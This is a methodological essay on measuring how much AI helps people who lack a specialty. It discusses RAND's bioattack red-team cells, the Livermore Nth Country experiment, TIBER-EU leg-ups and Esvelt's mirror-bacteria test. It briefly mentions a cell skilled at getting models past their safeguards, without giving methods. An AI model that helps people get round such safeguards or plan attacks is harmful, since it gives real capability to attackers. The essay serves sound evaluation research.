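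Recruiters can make it harder for applicants to hide expertise by asking about many fields, so that applicants cannot tell which one will disqualify them. They can also check university transcripts, employment histories, publications and public code. These records miss hobbies and skills learned from friends, so a short interview is still useful. Any quiz on the missing specialty should avoid the topic of the upcoming task, since the questions could give participants terms to search for later.

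Recruiters can test practical skills by asking people to do the work. The first task in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* was to prepare a series of 15 dye dilutions with errors of no more than 5%. So few participants succeeded that on the second day the organisers let those with errors of up to 10% move on. Those who still failed could go on to the next tasks after ten days. The participants were novices, so the low pass rate is not surprising. A similar dilution test would be a good minimum requirement for the colour bench, provided that recruiters first tried it on working chemists to see what standard is reasonable.

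### Making the arms alike

People who meet the same verified limits on expertise still differ in general ability, skill with AI, and competence in the retained domain. Random assignment balances these traits on average, but small groups can still differ by chance. *Restructure This* (2026) describes an experiment with 14 people on documentation for newcomers to software projects. The researchers required a year's experience with the programming language Python and balanced the groups only on earlier experience with language models. By chance, the two participants who had never used GitHub, a site where programmers share code, both ended up in the experimental group.

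#### Skill with AI

Organisers can balance the arms on AI skill or train everybody to a common standard. Balancing prevents the arms from differing in AI skill at the start, while training changes the kind of user that the result describes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to an arm. Even then, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine, and heavier users were not detectably more successful in the task that the researchers analysed. The paper suggests that using AI effectively may take more skill than the participants had, and recommends stronger training.

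This matters especially when the team lacks programmers, as on the colour bench, because excluding them probably also excludes many of the most practised AI users. If chemists then do badly with AI, researchers cannot tell whether the AI could not replace a programmer or the chemists did not know how to use it. Longer training for every arm would reduce this doubt.

#### General ability

Some people are better than others at solving unfamiliar problems in any subject. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance*, participants without AI were more likely to succeed at growing human cells if they had scored well on a test of nonverbal reasoning, with an odds ratio of 1.95, where 1 would mean no association. Among participants with AI, the ratio was 1.84, only slightly lower, though not statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that AI made general ability less important.

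Randomly assigning teams to AI or no AI does not prevent differences in general ability from distorting the gap between full and stripped teams. In the earlier worked example, S0 was 2.0, S1 was 3.0 and F0 was 4.0, so gap closure was 0.5. If half a point of the full teams' lead came from better general ability instead of specialist knowledge, the specialty would account for a gap of only 1.5, and AI would have closed two thirds of it. Unusually able stripped teams would cause the opposite error, making the specialty look less valuable than it is.

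#### Skill in the retained domain

Organisers can solve much of the problem by recruiting all the retained-domain experts as a single pool. For the colour bench, they could test the chemists' bench skills and reasoning, then randomly assign them to stripped or full teams. Each full team would have two chemists and a programmer, and each stripped team would have three chemists. The teams would then differ systematically only in the third member. Organisers could choose programmers whose reasoning scores are similar to those of the chemists they replace, although no test measures everything that makes a colleague useful.

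### RAND's red, crimson and black cells

An earlier exercise by Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research institution, shows how hard it is to interpret results when teams differ in several ways at once. The exercise tested two language models available in the summer of 2023, so its finding about AI is mainly of historical interest, but the effects of team composition are still relevant.

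The main comparison used 12 "red" cells of three people. Each cell was supposed to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with experience of language models. In each of four fictional scenarios, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. These mixed cells resemble full teams, although not all of their members were specialists in the kind of attack they were planning.

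Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, discussed them and then scored them again. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root to get a viability score. Uneven scores lower a plan's viability, so a plan scoring 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one scoring 3 and 3 gets 3.0. The red cells with AI averaged 3.30 and those without it 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan counted as satisfactory.

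Three additional cells worked on the third scenario. The two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The "black" cell knew language models very well but lacked experience in both biology and operations. The scores for this scenario were:

| Cell | Tools | Biology | Operations | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Internet only | 4.25 | 3.00 | 3.57 |
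| Red | Internet and LLM A | 1.25 | 4.50 | 2.37 |
| Red | Internet and LLM B | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Crimson | Internet and LLM A | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.12 |
| Crimson | Internet and LLM B | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Black | Internet and LLM B | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.24 |

The published figures for the second crimson cell are inconsistent. The viability formula, which reproduces every other row, gives 1.94 for scores of 3.00 and 1.25, but the published viability is 1.25. A biology score of 1.25 instead of 3.00 would produce that viability. But Mouton and colleagues describe the red cell with LLM A's 1.25 as the lowest biology score by far, and that would be wrong if a crimson cell had scored the same. It is unclear from the published data which figure is wrong.

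The error matters because the crimson cells had no biologists. If the score was 3.00, a cell without biologists came within half a point of the mixed cell that used the same model. If it was 1.25, the cell's biology was almost worthless. Either way, the crimson cells' overall viability was well below the 3.57 of the mixed cell without AI.

That shortfall does not show whether AI helped the crimson cells, because none of them worked without it, so researchers cannot calculate uplift or gap closure. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how much worse these cells might have done without AI. The cells also lacked both biology and experience with AI, and lacking either could explain a poor result. A cleaner test would have used a team with operational experience and good AI skills but no biology.

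The crimson cells had operational experience, yet neither scored higher on operations than the mixed cell that had only the internet. Their experience may have been of the wrong kind, or their weak biology may have spoiled the rest of the plan. Testing their operational skill before the exercise would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The black cell had no retained domain but produced the highest-scoring plan of the 15. Some of its lead may come from differences in how it was run and scored. The organisers added it partway through, after seeing other cells struggle to get useful answers from the models, and it started and finished later than the rest. Only four experts scored its plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average. Subtracting 0.50 would leave the black cell at about 4.7, behind one cell from another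 scenario but still more than a point above every other cell in its own scenario.

Walsh (2024) concluded from this result that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a language model. Mouton and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion about why their scores varied. This is plausible, but one black cell and two crimson cells are weak evidence for it. Scores varied widely even among the internet-only red cells, whose viability ranged from 2.99 to 4.32 across the four scenarios. One of those cells spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its assignment.

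### Research skill as a substitute for expertise

The black cell's members were experts at getting language models to bypass their safeguards, but judging by the chat logs and later discussions, this skill did not affect the outcome. Mouton and colleagues attribute the cell's biology score mainly to diligent reading and good interpretation of published biology research. (Walsh wrongly describes these papers as being about language models.) The cell also did not depend on the model for the central ideas of its operational plan. Its members had no expertise in biology or operations, but they filled much of the gap through research.

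An analyst who used the mixed cell with only the internet as the baseline might have credited AI with the black cell's entire 1.67-point advantage. The right comparison would have been a similar group of strong researchers with the same library access and deadline, but no AI. If that group had also scored about 5, the uplift would have been close to zero.

Other studies also show people making up for missing expertise without AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance*, 55.3% of the novices with only the internet succeeded at the cell-growing task, a skill people traditionally learn from a mentor. The paper describes this as much higher than anticipated, although its sample-size calculation assumed 53%. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos can evidently convey some of the practical know-how that written instructions leave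 out.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with a written source. In one long virology task, they gave the key scientific paper to participants both with and without AI. Those without AI scored 0.582 and those with it 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the other seven sets of tasks, participants with AI did better. They suggest that supplying the paper meant participants had to read rather than search, which removed much of AI's advantage. Faults in the task instructions and some refusals by the AI models make this result less certain, but the explanation fits the black cell's experience.

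If AI mainly helps people find the right papers, its uplift will be large among weak researchers and small among strong ones. The measured uplift will then depend partly on who is recruited, as the result did in the Nth Country Experiment, whose organisers chose trained physicists. Recruiters can test research skill by giving every applicant an hour to answer questions from unfamiliar papers in a field unrelated to the exercise. They can use the scores to balance the groups with and without AI, then report uplift separately for strong and weak researchers. Strong researchers without AI are the most demanding baseline and a reasonable model of a capable attacker who lacks one specialty.

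## Restricting what experts may know and see

Recruitment determines what participants know on the first day. They can later learn about the missing specialty from the organisers' answers, people working nearby or documents, so even a team recruited without that specialty needs rules about what information it can get. A knowledge firewall depends entirely on such rules.

The fullest public record of such rules comes from the Nth Country Experiment, which the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, ran from 1964 to 1967. The laboratory designed nuclear weapons for the United States, and its managers wanted to know how hard it would be for a small country to design one without access to secrets. According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), they asked whether a few capable physicists with no weapons background could produce a credible design from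 unclassified information. Government reviewers have removed most of the technical content from the public documents, but the documents still describe much of the method.

The exercise mixed the two designs, with physics as the retained domain and weapon design as the missing one. David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden had all received doctorates in 1964 in branches of physics unrelated to weapons, so most of their ignorance of weapon design was real, as in a stripped team. But they worked among people who had the missing knowledge, and the organisers had to keep it from them. The laboratory could hardly have put them elsewhere, because they needed security clearances and a guarded site even to work on ideas they had taken from public libraries. American law treats any nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody creates it, according to the National Security Archive (2025),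 a research group that publishes declassified documents.

Selden had studied as much nuclear physics as he could for his job interview, and he was puzzled that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew. He understood why only after he heard about the experiment.

### The operating rules

A. J. Hudgins, the physicists' only contact with the supervising committee, gave them a short memorandum at the start. Its main rules were:

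- The physicists could use any unclassified source, but they had to be able to identify every one.
- They had to avoid classified information conscientiously.
- They and the committee had to put everything about the substance of the work in writing.
- They could ask for calculations, literature searches or other help only through the committee, and each request had to define the problem and the result they wanted.
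- They could assume that a workshop could make any material into any shape.

*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains why communication had to be in writing. An expert who hears a good or bad idea may raise an eyebrow, which tells the person proposing it something that no document records. Written exchanges prevent such cues and leave a complete record of what passed in each direction.

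The committee stood in for the rest of the imaginary country. When the physicists wanted an experiment, they described it, and laboratory staff told them what the result would have been. Towards the end of 1965, the physicists used this method to test a second version of one component, which they adopted with small changes. In April 1967 they ran a hypothetical test of the whole design. The committee also set constraints. Acting as the country's treasury, for instance, it ruled that the country could afford only one of two expensive materials.

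Experts who answer requests can easily become a source of expertise, so Livermore took two precautions. The staff's experiments could use only techniques in the open literature, and staff never volunteered anything the physicists hadn't asked for. Dobson and colleagues compare the committee to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way. They recognised that withholding information might make the work harder than in a real country, where a colleague would surely say something. However, asking the right questions seemed to the physicists to be a major part of the problem, and a more helpful committee would have solved that part for them.

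The same rule would suit the colour bench. Chemists who submit a program for a test run should get back the colour readings and the final positions of the equipment, but no diagnosis. If they ask whether the arm was holding a beaker, staff should answer only that question. The staff should not know which cells have AI, and every cell should wait equally long for a reply, since chemists could take an unusually slow answer as a sign that they had asked a good question.

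The rule about workshops also narrowed the task to design, because it removed the work of obtaining and shaping materials. *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), an article on a blog about nuclear secrecy, objects to headlines about students who "built" a bomb, because the physicists did not build anything. Much of the tacit knowledge in weapons work concerns handling materials and assembling parts, and the experiment provides no evidence about whether capable outsiders could succeed without that knowledge.

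The restriction on what Dobson and Selden could learn continued after they finished the design. They spent months briefing government agencies about their work, and the organisers warned each audience not to ask questions that revealed or implied anything secret. The organisers lifted the restriction only in September 1968, when the laboratory staff discussed the experiment openly with Dobson and Selden.

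### What got through

Before the final hypothetical test, Dobson and Selden recorded every possible leak they could think of. Their log, which Frank reproduces with some passages missing, is a useful model because it covers much more than secret documents. It begins with what they knew beforehand. Dobson's wife had worked at Livermore as a chemistry technician until 1961, and he had learned from her that the chemists worked late during test series. Selden had taken a course with a professor who reminisced about wartime Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were designed, and had heard a three-hour army lecture on the effects of nuclear weapons. It then lists, by number, the laboratory buildings each man had entered and why.

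A colleague who assumed that Dobson was joining the weapons programme began to tell him what had surprised him most about one kind of weapon, and Dobson cut him off and left. In July 1966 Selden heard someone in the next office drawing on a blackboard, caught one technical word and walked out. He later explained the project to the speaker, who agreed to warn him in future and said that if Selden had listened earlier, it would probably have disqualified him. When a colleague saw computer printouts all over Selden's desk and asked whether he was writing a new program, Selden replied that he liked to write codes.

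Other hints came from objects and from other people's behaviour. In the summer of 1965 the physicists noticed an odd paperweight on a colleague's desk and speculated about it, but they never found out what it was because they did not want to ask. That autumn the department secretary hurried round collecting notices of a seminar, which somebody had distributed before the subject was declassified. The notice had not stood out until then, but the physicists could tell from its withdrawal that the laboratory considered the material in its title important.

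Dobson observed that none of the remarks in the log would have counted as a possible leak if they had come from an outsider who knew nothing about weapons. They mattered because the speakers were in a position to know. This makes a firewall harder to enforce by searching transcripts for forbidden facts, since a harmless-sounding sentence from an organiser may be more informative than a technical one from a stranger.

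Encouragement also reached the participants from outside. Selden had one encounter outside the laboratory, whose details are still secret. He learned no new facts from it, but he came away believing that he might pass for a bomb designer. Dobson wrote that Selden's new confidence in their grasp of one part of the physics had greatly encouraged him too. A team that knows it is on the right track will persist where another would give up. If an organiser on the colour bench tells frustrated chemists that they are nearly there, they have received help that came from neither the AI nor a manual.

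Few later exercises have published anything as candid as this log, but it has obvious weaknesses. Its writers reported on themselves, partly from memory, and could not record a hint that influenced them without their noticing. Somebody did check their vocabulary by asking where they had found a particular technical word and symbol. Such checks are one way to detect leakage, and organisers can use them more systematically.

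### What the restrictions cost

The laboratory planned for one year, but the physicists submitted their complete report in December 1966, after two and a half years and about three person-years of work. Part of the delay was unrelated to secrecy. Dobson and Pipkorn worked part-time, the three tended to work separately early on and duplicated some of each other's efforts, and they worked hardest when the committee was about to inspect their notebooks. The firewall also slowed them in at least four ways.

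Wording the questions took time because the physicists had to explain enough of their thinking for staff to give a suitable answer. They then had to work out what the answer meant, and misunderstandings were inevitable.

In the early period, the physicists also postponed some questions and dropped others because they were reluctant to look foolish to the senior members of the laboratory who would read their requests. Later they avoided one request in the hope of finishing sooner, but then spent considerably longer making sure that their own estimates were good enough.

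Nobody outside the team could argue with its members, and Frank considered it a serious loss that they never had to explain and defend their ideas to a larger group of equally talented people with different interests.

Keeping records also took a lot of time, though the published figures differ. In the 1967 report, the physicists put the writing of their final report at about half a person-year, a sixth of the total. Two years later, Dobson and colleagues put the final report and other documentation at almost half of the three person-years. The later figure may include notebooks and written requests, but Dobson and colleagues do not explain the difference.

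In an exercise with AI, these burdens would not fall equally on every arm. An AI system can draft a clear request in seconds and discuss an idea at any hour without making anybody feel foolish. Firewalled experts with AI would therefore avoid much of the burden that slowed the Livermore physicists, while those without it would bear all of it. The measured uplift would then include relief from a handicap that the organisers created and that a real attacker with a few confederates might not have. If the full teams work without a request channel, they avoid the burden too, which widens the gap between full and firewalled teams for reasons unrelated to expertise.

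Much of this is avoidable. Organisers can make every arm, including the full teams, request test runs through the same channel, using a standard form on which participants state what they want to know and what they expect to happen. The people who read the requests should be strangers with no influence over the participants' careers. Each cell could also meet regularly with an outsider from the retained domain (a second chemist, for the colour bench), so that cells without AI have somebody to argue with.

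### What Livermore could conclude

The laboratory counted the experiment as a success. In an interview cited by the National Security Archive, Dobson recalled Frank telling him that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". In the formal review, however, two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, judged that the designers' confidence in their prediction of the explosion's strength was unwarranted. The laboratory's own calculations, made with programs the designers did not have, also differed from some of the designers' figures. A credible design meant one that experts expected to work after checking it on a computer.

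Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory hired selectively, especially for postdoctoral positions, and looked for people who had shown they could do independent research. He placed all three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. This supports the view, suggested by RAND's black cell, that research skill can make up for much missing expertise. It also means that the experiment gives little indication of what an average physicist would have achieved.

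Eby and Germain added that the designers' tastes had probably shaped the project. The physicists chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because they found it more sophisticated and appealing. The reviewers thought this a natural choice for a scientist but doubted that a government in a hurry would make it. The physicists wrote that they could have submitted the simpler design much sooner. They would also have submitted an earlier version of the harder design if they had known how long the improvements would take. The figure of three person-years is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum effort, because it reflects how long these three people took to satisfy themselves.

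An exercise with AI has the same problem, since participants may enjoy the intellectual challenge and ignore a dull solution that an attacker would prefer. Fixing the goal, deadline and reward in advance helps. Livermore asked for a "militarily significant" result without defining it, and let the physicists decide when they had finished.

The experiment also had no comparison group of similar physicists with access to weapons designers, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from missing knowledge. The experiment's physicists declined to compare their progress with that of wartime Los Alamos, which had more people, including some of the best physicists in the world. Their own advantages were twenty years of published research and the knowledge that a bomb was possible, which no firewall could have removed.

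### Limiting tools but not skill

Exercises can also restrict equipment. In June 1997 the United States military held Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, played hostile states and broke into Defense Department computers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of declassified briefing slides, records that all of these attacks used commonly available hacking tools. An accompanying attack on power and telephone systems was only simulated, using knowledge from public sources. The NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, gave a similar account at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, published as *Cyber Attack* (1998).

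There is less evidence that the team had orders to use nothing else. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* states that the exercise allowed no classified code. It quotes interviews with two former NSA officials, but neither mentions such a ban in the quoted remarks. One, a lawyer who helped design the exercise, spoke only of strict legal limits.

The team gave up the NSA's secret tools, whether by rule or by choice, but kept its members' skill. Minihan concluded that real adversaries could do worse damage, since they might have better tools and more time. Martelle (2018) reports in *Eligible Receiver 97* that the team's chief targeting officer said afterwards that it had used only about 30% of what it could have. Both men were thinking of stronger attackers. We can learn much less from the exercise about weaker ones, because people without the NSA team's experience might have achieved very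 little with the same downloaded programs.

Minihan nevertheless wrote that the exercise showed what "a moderately sophisticated adversary" could do with fewer than thirty people and little money. That conclusion holds only if the team's know-how was fairly common. It gained some support the following February, when two 16-year-olds in California, possibly with help from a foreign mentor, got into defence computers with tools that the Joint Chiefs' slides describe as only moderately sophisticated. But restricting experts' tools is not enough to measure the effect of missing expertise, because programmers who give up their favourite software keep their skills.

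### Information packs

Livermore let its physicists search for anything unclassified. An exercise can instead give every cell the same pack of documents and forbid other sources. This makes leakage easier to spot, because any fact in the work must come from the pack, the AI or a participant's prior knowledge. It also gives all cells the same starting point, whereas what people find in an open search depends partly on luck.

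But choosing the documents is part of the missing specialist's job. If the pack includes the key paper, as in Zhang and colleagues' virology task, the exercise would not measure any uplift from finding the right source.

Forbidding sources outside the pack causes the opposite error. An AI system has learned from a large part of the published literature, so participants who have one can draw on far more than the pack contains, while the others cannot search the web. The difference between the groups would then include whatever a search engine could have supplied. A pack works best as a supplement to ordinary web search, which is open to every group, and contains what a single-domain attacker would certainly have, such as the instrument makers' manuals for the colour bench.

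*Unique mission focuses on exposing systems' vulnerabilities* (Kleiman, 2006) describes the Space Countermeasures Hands On Program, an American military programme that looked for weaknesses in military space systems and, like Livermore, left the search open. Each exercise lasted about four months and usually involved four junior Air Force officers with technical degrees but no prior knowledge of the system. They worked from open sources, briefed the system's owners halfway through and handed over several binders of findings at the end. The programme recruited a new team every time because professional analysts tend to assume that an enemy will act as they would.

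Using a new team is a simple way to guard against one kind of leakage, because people who have done one exercise bring its lessons to the next. The binders let the owners see where each idea came from. But the officers could also telephone people who held information legitimately and persuade them to share it. That is realistic, but it makes the term "open source" imprecise, since some of those people were presumably insiders. An exercise with AI should count these conversations separately, as help from a human expert.

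The programme's chief described its work as a complement to conventional expert analysis. The programme had no cells with full knowledge of the system, so it could show that outsiders had found a weakness but not how many weaknesses they had missed.

### Staged disclosure

A strict firewall can waste most of an exercise. If chemists spend two days failing to connect to the robot arm, the researchers learn nothing about whether AI could have helped them with the later tasks. *Staged disclosure* means releasing restricted information in planned steps, so that a stuck team can move on.

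Under TIBER-EU, a European framework for security testing, banks and other financial institutions let a red team of testers attack their live systems while a few informed employees supervise. When the testers cannot advance by themselves and have no reasonable alternative, the supervisors may give them a *leg-up*, meaning information or assistance that lets them continue. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU* (2025) planning guidance requires the red team to plan in advance when and how it will receive leg-ups if it cannot reach a milestone. The ECB's companion reporting guidance requires the final report to list every leg-up.

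The *TIBER-NO Leg-up Guidance* from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, distinguishes two types of leg-up. An information leg-up saves the testers the time of searching for something, and an access leg-up lets them into part of the network. Giving testers information is justified on the grounds that they would eventually find it with enough time or resources. That is reasonable for professional hackers working to a deadline. But applying the same reasoning to a team that lacks some expertise assumes the answer to what the exercise is meant to test, because that team might never find the information.

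Leg-ups in an uplift study should therefore affect the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 cells with AI and 12 without start work on the colour bench. After four hours, eight cells with AI and three without have made the arm move. The uplift for this stage is five cells in 12, or 42 percentage points, and later events should not change it. The organisers then offer every cell the same working program for moving the arm and start the next stage, in which the cells have to make the bench mix the right colour.

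Every cell should receive the offer, including those that have already succeeded. If only the failures received it, they might end up with better code than the successes, which would bias the second comparison against AI. The offer should come at a preset time, because staff who decide case by case may help the cells they like or wait longer for those they think are close. Even with these precautions, the second stage measures only what AI adds for people who have already had some expert help. This is narrower than what the first stage measures, so the second stage should have its own score. Adding the two scores together without a penalty for help would credit the cells with the organisers' work.

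### A subject the experts have never met

Organisers can avoid much of the difficulty of keeping knowledge from people by choosing a question whose answer hardly anybody knows yet. Esvelt had an unusual chance to do this because he had co-written a 299-page report on the dangers of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Before the report came out in December 2024, he tested whether AI could help other biologists reach its conclusions (Esvelt, 2025, *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*).

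The 12 participants had graduate training in biology and did not know about the report. Esvelt randomly assigned ten to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two to use web search alone. All 12 had one hour to predict what would happen if somebody created and released such bacteria. Esvelt also questioned two models himself, trying not to give anything away, and after 15 minutes submitted the models' own summaries of the conversations. His baseline was a 2010 magazine article, the most relevant public text he could find. Copies of Sonnet graded the article and the submissions using a 100-point scheme based on the unpublished report.

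| Who did the work | Help used | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten biologists unaware of the report | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search | 28.5 (average) |
| Two biologists unaware of the report | Web search | 43.5 (average) |
| None | 2010 magazine article | 36 |
| Esvelt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.2 |
| Esvelt | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model | 5 |

The comparison between the two groups of biologists has almost no statistical value because one group contained only two people. The scores show no benefit from AI, but the comparison could have missed a benefit large enough to be useful. The comparison with the article is a little more informative, since ten trained biologists using a capable model scored slightly lower on average than a text anybody could have found. Many of them accepted an early error in the model's output and built on it. Current models are much stronger, so these scores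 don't show what AI can do today.

The study remains interesting mainly because Esvelt scored almost three times as high as the other biologists with the same model and a quarter of the time. As far as he could tell, he typed no facts that the scoring scheme would reward. But he asked the model to give examples, extrapolate and reconsider, whether or not it had been right, and he did not pursue irrelevant topics it raised. He acknowledged that this had almost certainly raised the score, and that it is hard to tell whether an expert's prompts are leaking information.

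Esvelt questioned the smaller model in a similar way and it scored 5. This is some reassurance, because it shows that his prompts alone did not contain the answers. But a stronger model may also be better at picking up hints, and Esvelt could not be sure that he had helped both equally. If another ten unaware biologists had been told to follow his general habits (ask for examples, ask the model to reconsider, do so every time), their scores would have shown how much of his lead came from technique and how much from knowing where to look.

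Esvelt proposes four stages for a model's ability to reveal a new threat. At the first, the model cannot reason about the threat even when an expert who already knows of it asks the questions. At the second it succeeds with such an expert, at the third with an expert who is unaware of the threat, and at the fourth with an unskilled person. If information leaks through the firewall, experts who know the answer and try to behave as if they did not may get second-stage results from a model, which the organisers may then report as third-stage.

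Testing experts on a subject unknown to them has two limits. The biologists lacked only one set of conclusions rather than a whole field, so the study was more about discovery than about replacing a specialist. The question also works only while its answer is secret. The report on mirror bacteria has been public for two years, and newer models have probably learned from it. Esvelt expects it to be difficult to find another such question, because that requires experts who hold a dangerous secret and can test each new model securely.

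For harmless tasks, organisers can invent something that no participant or AI system has seen before, such as a new command language for the colour bench's robot arm. Programmers could then no longer rely on knowing particular commands, but they would still know how to read an error message, change one thing at a time and suspect the simplest cause first. The measured uplift might also be too low, because models are presumably better at languages they have seen in training.

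## Whether experts can set aside what they know

Even with an invented command language, organisers have to rely on telling programmers not to use what they already know. Psychologists have tested such instructions since the 1970s, with mostly discouraging results. Some kinds of knowledge should be easier to hold back than others, though.

### Five routes of leakage

Even if chemists who program well agree to work on the colour bench as if they could not program, their knowledge of software could still affect the work in five ways.

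The simplest way experts use what they know is *recalling a fact*. Suppose a program stops because it lacks an import statement, and a chemist remembers the missing line and types it. An instruction not to use prior knowledge could plausibly prevent this, because the chemist can tell that the line came from memory and leave it out. Breaking the rule would also leave evidence, since neither the AI nor a manual would have supplied the line.

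Knowledge also leaks through *framing*, the way a person first sees a problem. If the bench gets every third colour wrong, a chemist with no software skills might blame a stale dye. A programmer notices the regular interval, suspects a counting error in the code, and tells the AI that every third run fails. This gives the AI half of the diagnosis without mentioning software. Learning and the Brain's *How Do Experts Think?* describes research by Goldwater in which geoscientists spontaneously offered causal analogies for a question about a balloon, because their field includes Archimedes' principle. Vision scientists did not, and neither group offered many causal analogies for a question about catching a cold. If experts see a problem in their own field's terms before they have decided anything, telling them to set aside what they know comes too late to prevent it.

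A third route is *knowing which question to ask*. A chemist might ask the AI why the robot keeps spilling, whereas a programmer would ask whether the arm finishes one movement before the next command starts. The AI could then write the whole correction, and anyone reading the log would credit it with the solution. Telling programmers to ask only what a chemist would ask would not help much, because they would first have to work out what that is. Esvelt had the same problem when he questioned models about mirror bacteria. Organisers could instead limit participants to telling the AI what they saw the equipment do. But a real chemist could ask anything, so this limit might make the AI look less useful than it is.

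Experts are also better at *spotting the AI's errors*. Suppose the AI writes a program that erases the earlier colour readings each time it runs. A programmer who has been told not to correct the line may still suspect it, and ask the AI to check its work or run a small test first. Other programmers may overcompensate and accept blunders that a real chemist would have caught, such as mixing colours before a beaker has been fetched. On real equipment, nobody should run a command they know to be dangerous, so someone outside the cells has to screen programs for hazards in every arm.

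The last route is *knowing that a solution exists*. Programmers know that benches like this one can work, and that an hour of patient work usually fixes the kind of error message on the screen. Chemists without that knowledge may decide that the equipment is broken and give up. Instructions cannot remove the programmers' confidence, just as the Livermore physicists could not forget that atomic bombs worked. Organisers can even it out by telling every cell that the task is possible, but this will also encourage stripped teams that might otherwise have given up.

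### Experiments on hindsight

Much of the research concerns people who know how something turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave Israeli students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. The students estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Some read only the description. Others, in four groups, also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

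In a second experiment, Fischhoff named an outcome to 80 students and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The outcome still raised their estimates by 9.2 points on average, which was not significantly less than in the first experiment. Another 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, and the outcome raised their estimates by 8.7 points.

The second experiment has some weaknesses. Fischhoff reused the uninformed estimates from the first experiment instead of recruiting a new comparison group. The effect also varied, from about 1 point for the Gurkha war to about 14 for one of the therapy cases. Fischhoff could explain the weak result for the war only as sampling error.

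The students' ratings of the evidence bear more directly on framing. The description of the war mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read of a British victory rated this fact's importance at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for students who had read no outcome. Students whom Fischhoff asked to ignore the victory believed they would have seen the fact's importance anyway. Those who knew an outcome also reported relying more on outside knowledge. Fischhoff suggests that knowing what happened may help people see where to look for reasons, which is close to knowing which question to ask.

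Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a bias of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and their exploratory analysis combining all their comparisons found an effect of only 0.12. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), may not be separate evidence, because FORRT quotes its result in almost the same words that Seda and colleagues use, and both studies also examined symptoms of depression.

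These estimates differ so much that organisers cannot correct their results by subtracting a published figure. They would have to measure the bias among their own experts.

### Predicting what less informed people would do

A firewall requires the chemists who program to ignore what they know about programming and also to judge how a chemist who can't program would proceed. But people who know more than others tend to overestimate what the others know, which economists and psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*.

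Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether the curse of knowledge persists when people are paid for accuracy. They first asked 51 business students to predict eight companies' 1980 earnings from financial reports. Other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included, and guessed the first group's average prediction. To guess well, they had to ignore the actual earnings. Another 31 students, who did not see those earnings, guessed the same average without systematic error.

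Thirty-two of the informed students worked alone and earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer. Thirteen of these also learned the right answer after each guess. The guesses still leaned towards the actual earnings, and feedback made no apparent difference. Because all 32 had this incentive, the experiment shows that the bias persists when people are paid for accuracy, but not whether payment reduces it.

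One of the reports suggests how the bias arises. It said that an acquisition had lowered a company's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would probably matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. Somebody who knows this sees the remark as an obvious clue and can easily assume that everybody would have noticed it. Similarly, a programmer who knows the cause of a fault may think that any chemist would have found it.

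Camerer and colleagues found that trading in a market reduced the bias. After another 18 students traded certificates that paid out according to the first group's prediction, their guesses showed about half as much bias as those of people working alone. The less biased traders made slightly more than their share of bids and deals, so the others may have learned from them. Firewalled cells have no market, but their members could challenge one another by asking whether a chemist would have thought of something. It is unclear whether that would work as well, because the traders could earn money by being less biased than the rest, whereas everyone in a cell wants the bench to run.

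People with more expertise may be worse at predicting how beginners will perform. OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, describes a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds in which people predicted how long beginners would need to learn simple mobile-phone tasks, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. Experts underestimated the time, and the error grew with their expertise. Skilled programmers who sincerely tried to act like chemists on the colour bench would therefore tend to stay stuck for too short a time.

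Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, offer an explanation relevant to how organisers word their instructions. In the first of their four experiments, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, learned the right answers, and estimated how many people would know each answer without having studied it. They did this three times with the same questions. By the third round, they overestimated other people's knowledge more and were worse at telling hard questions from easy ones.

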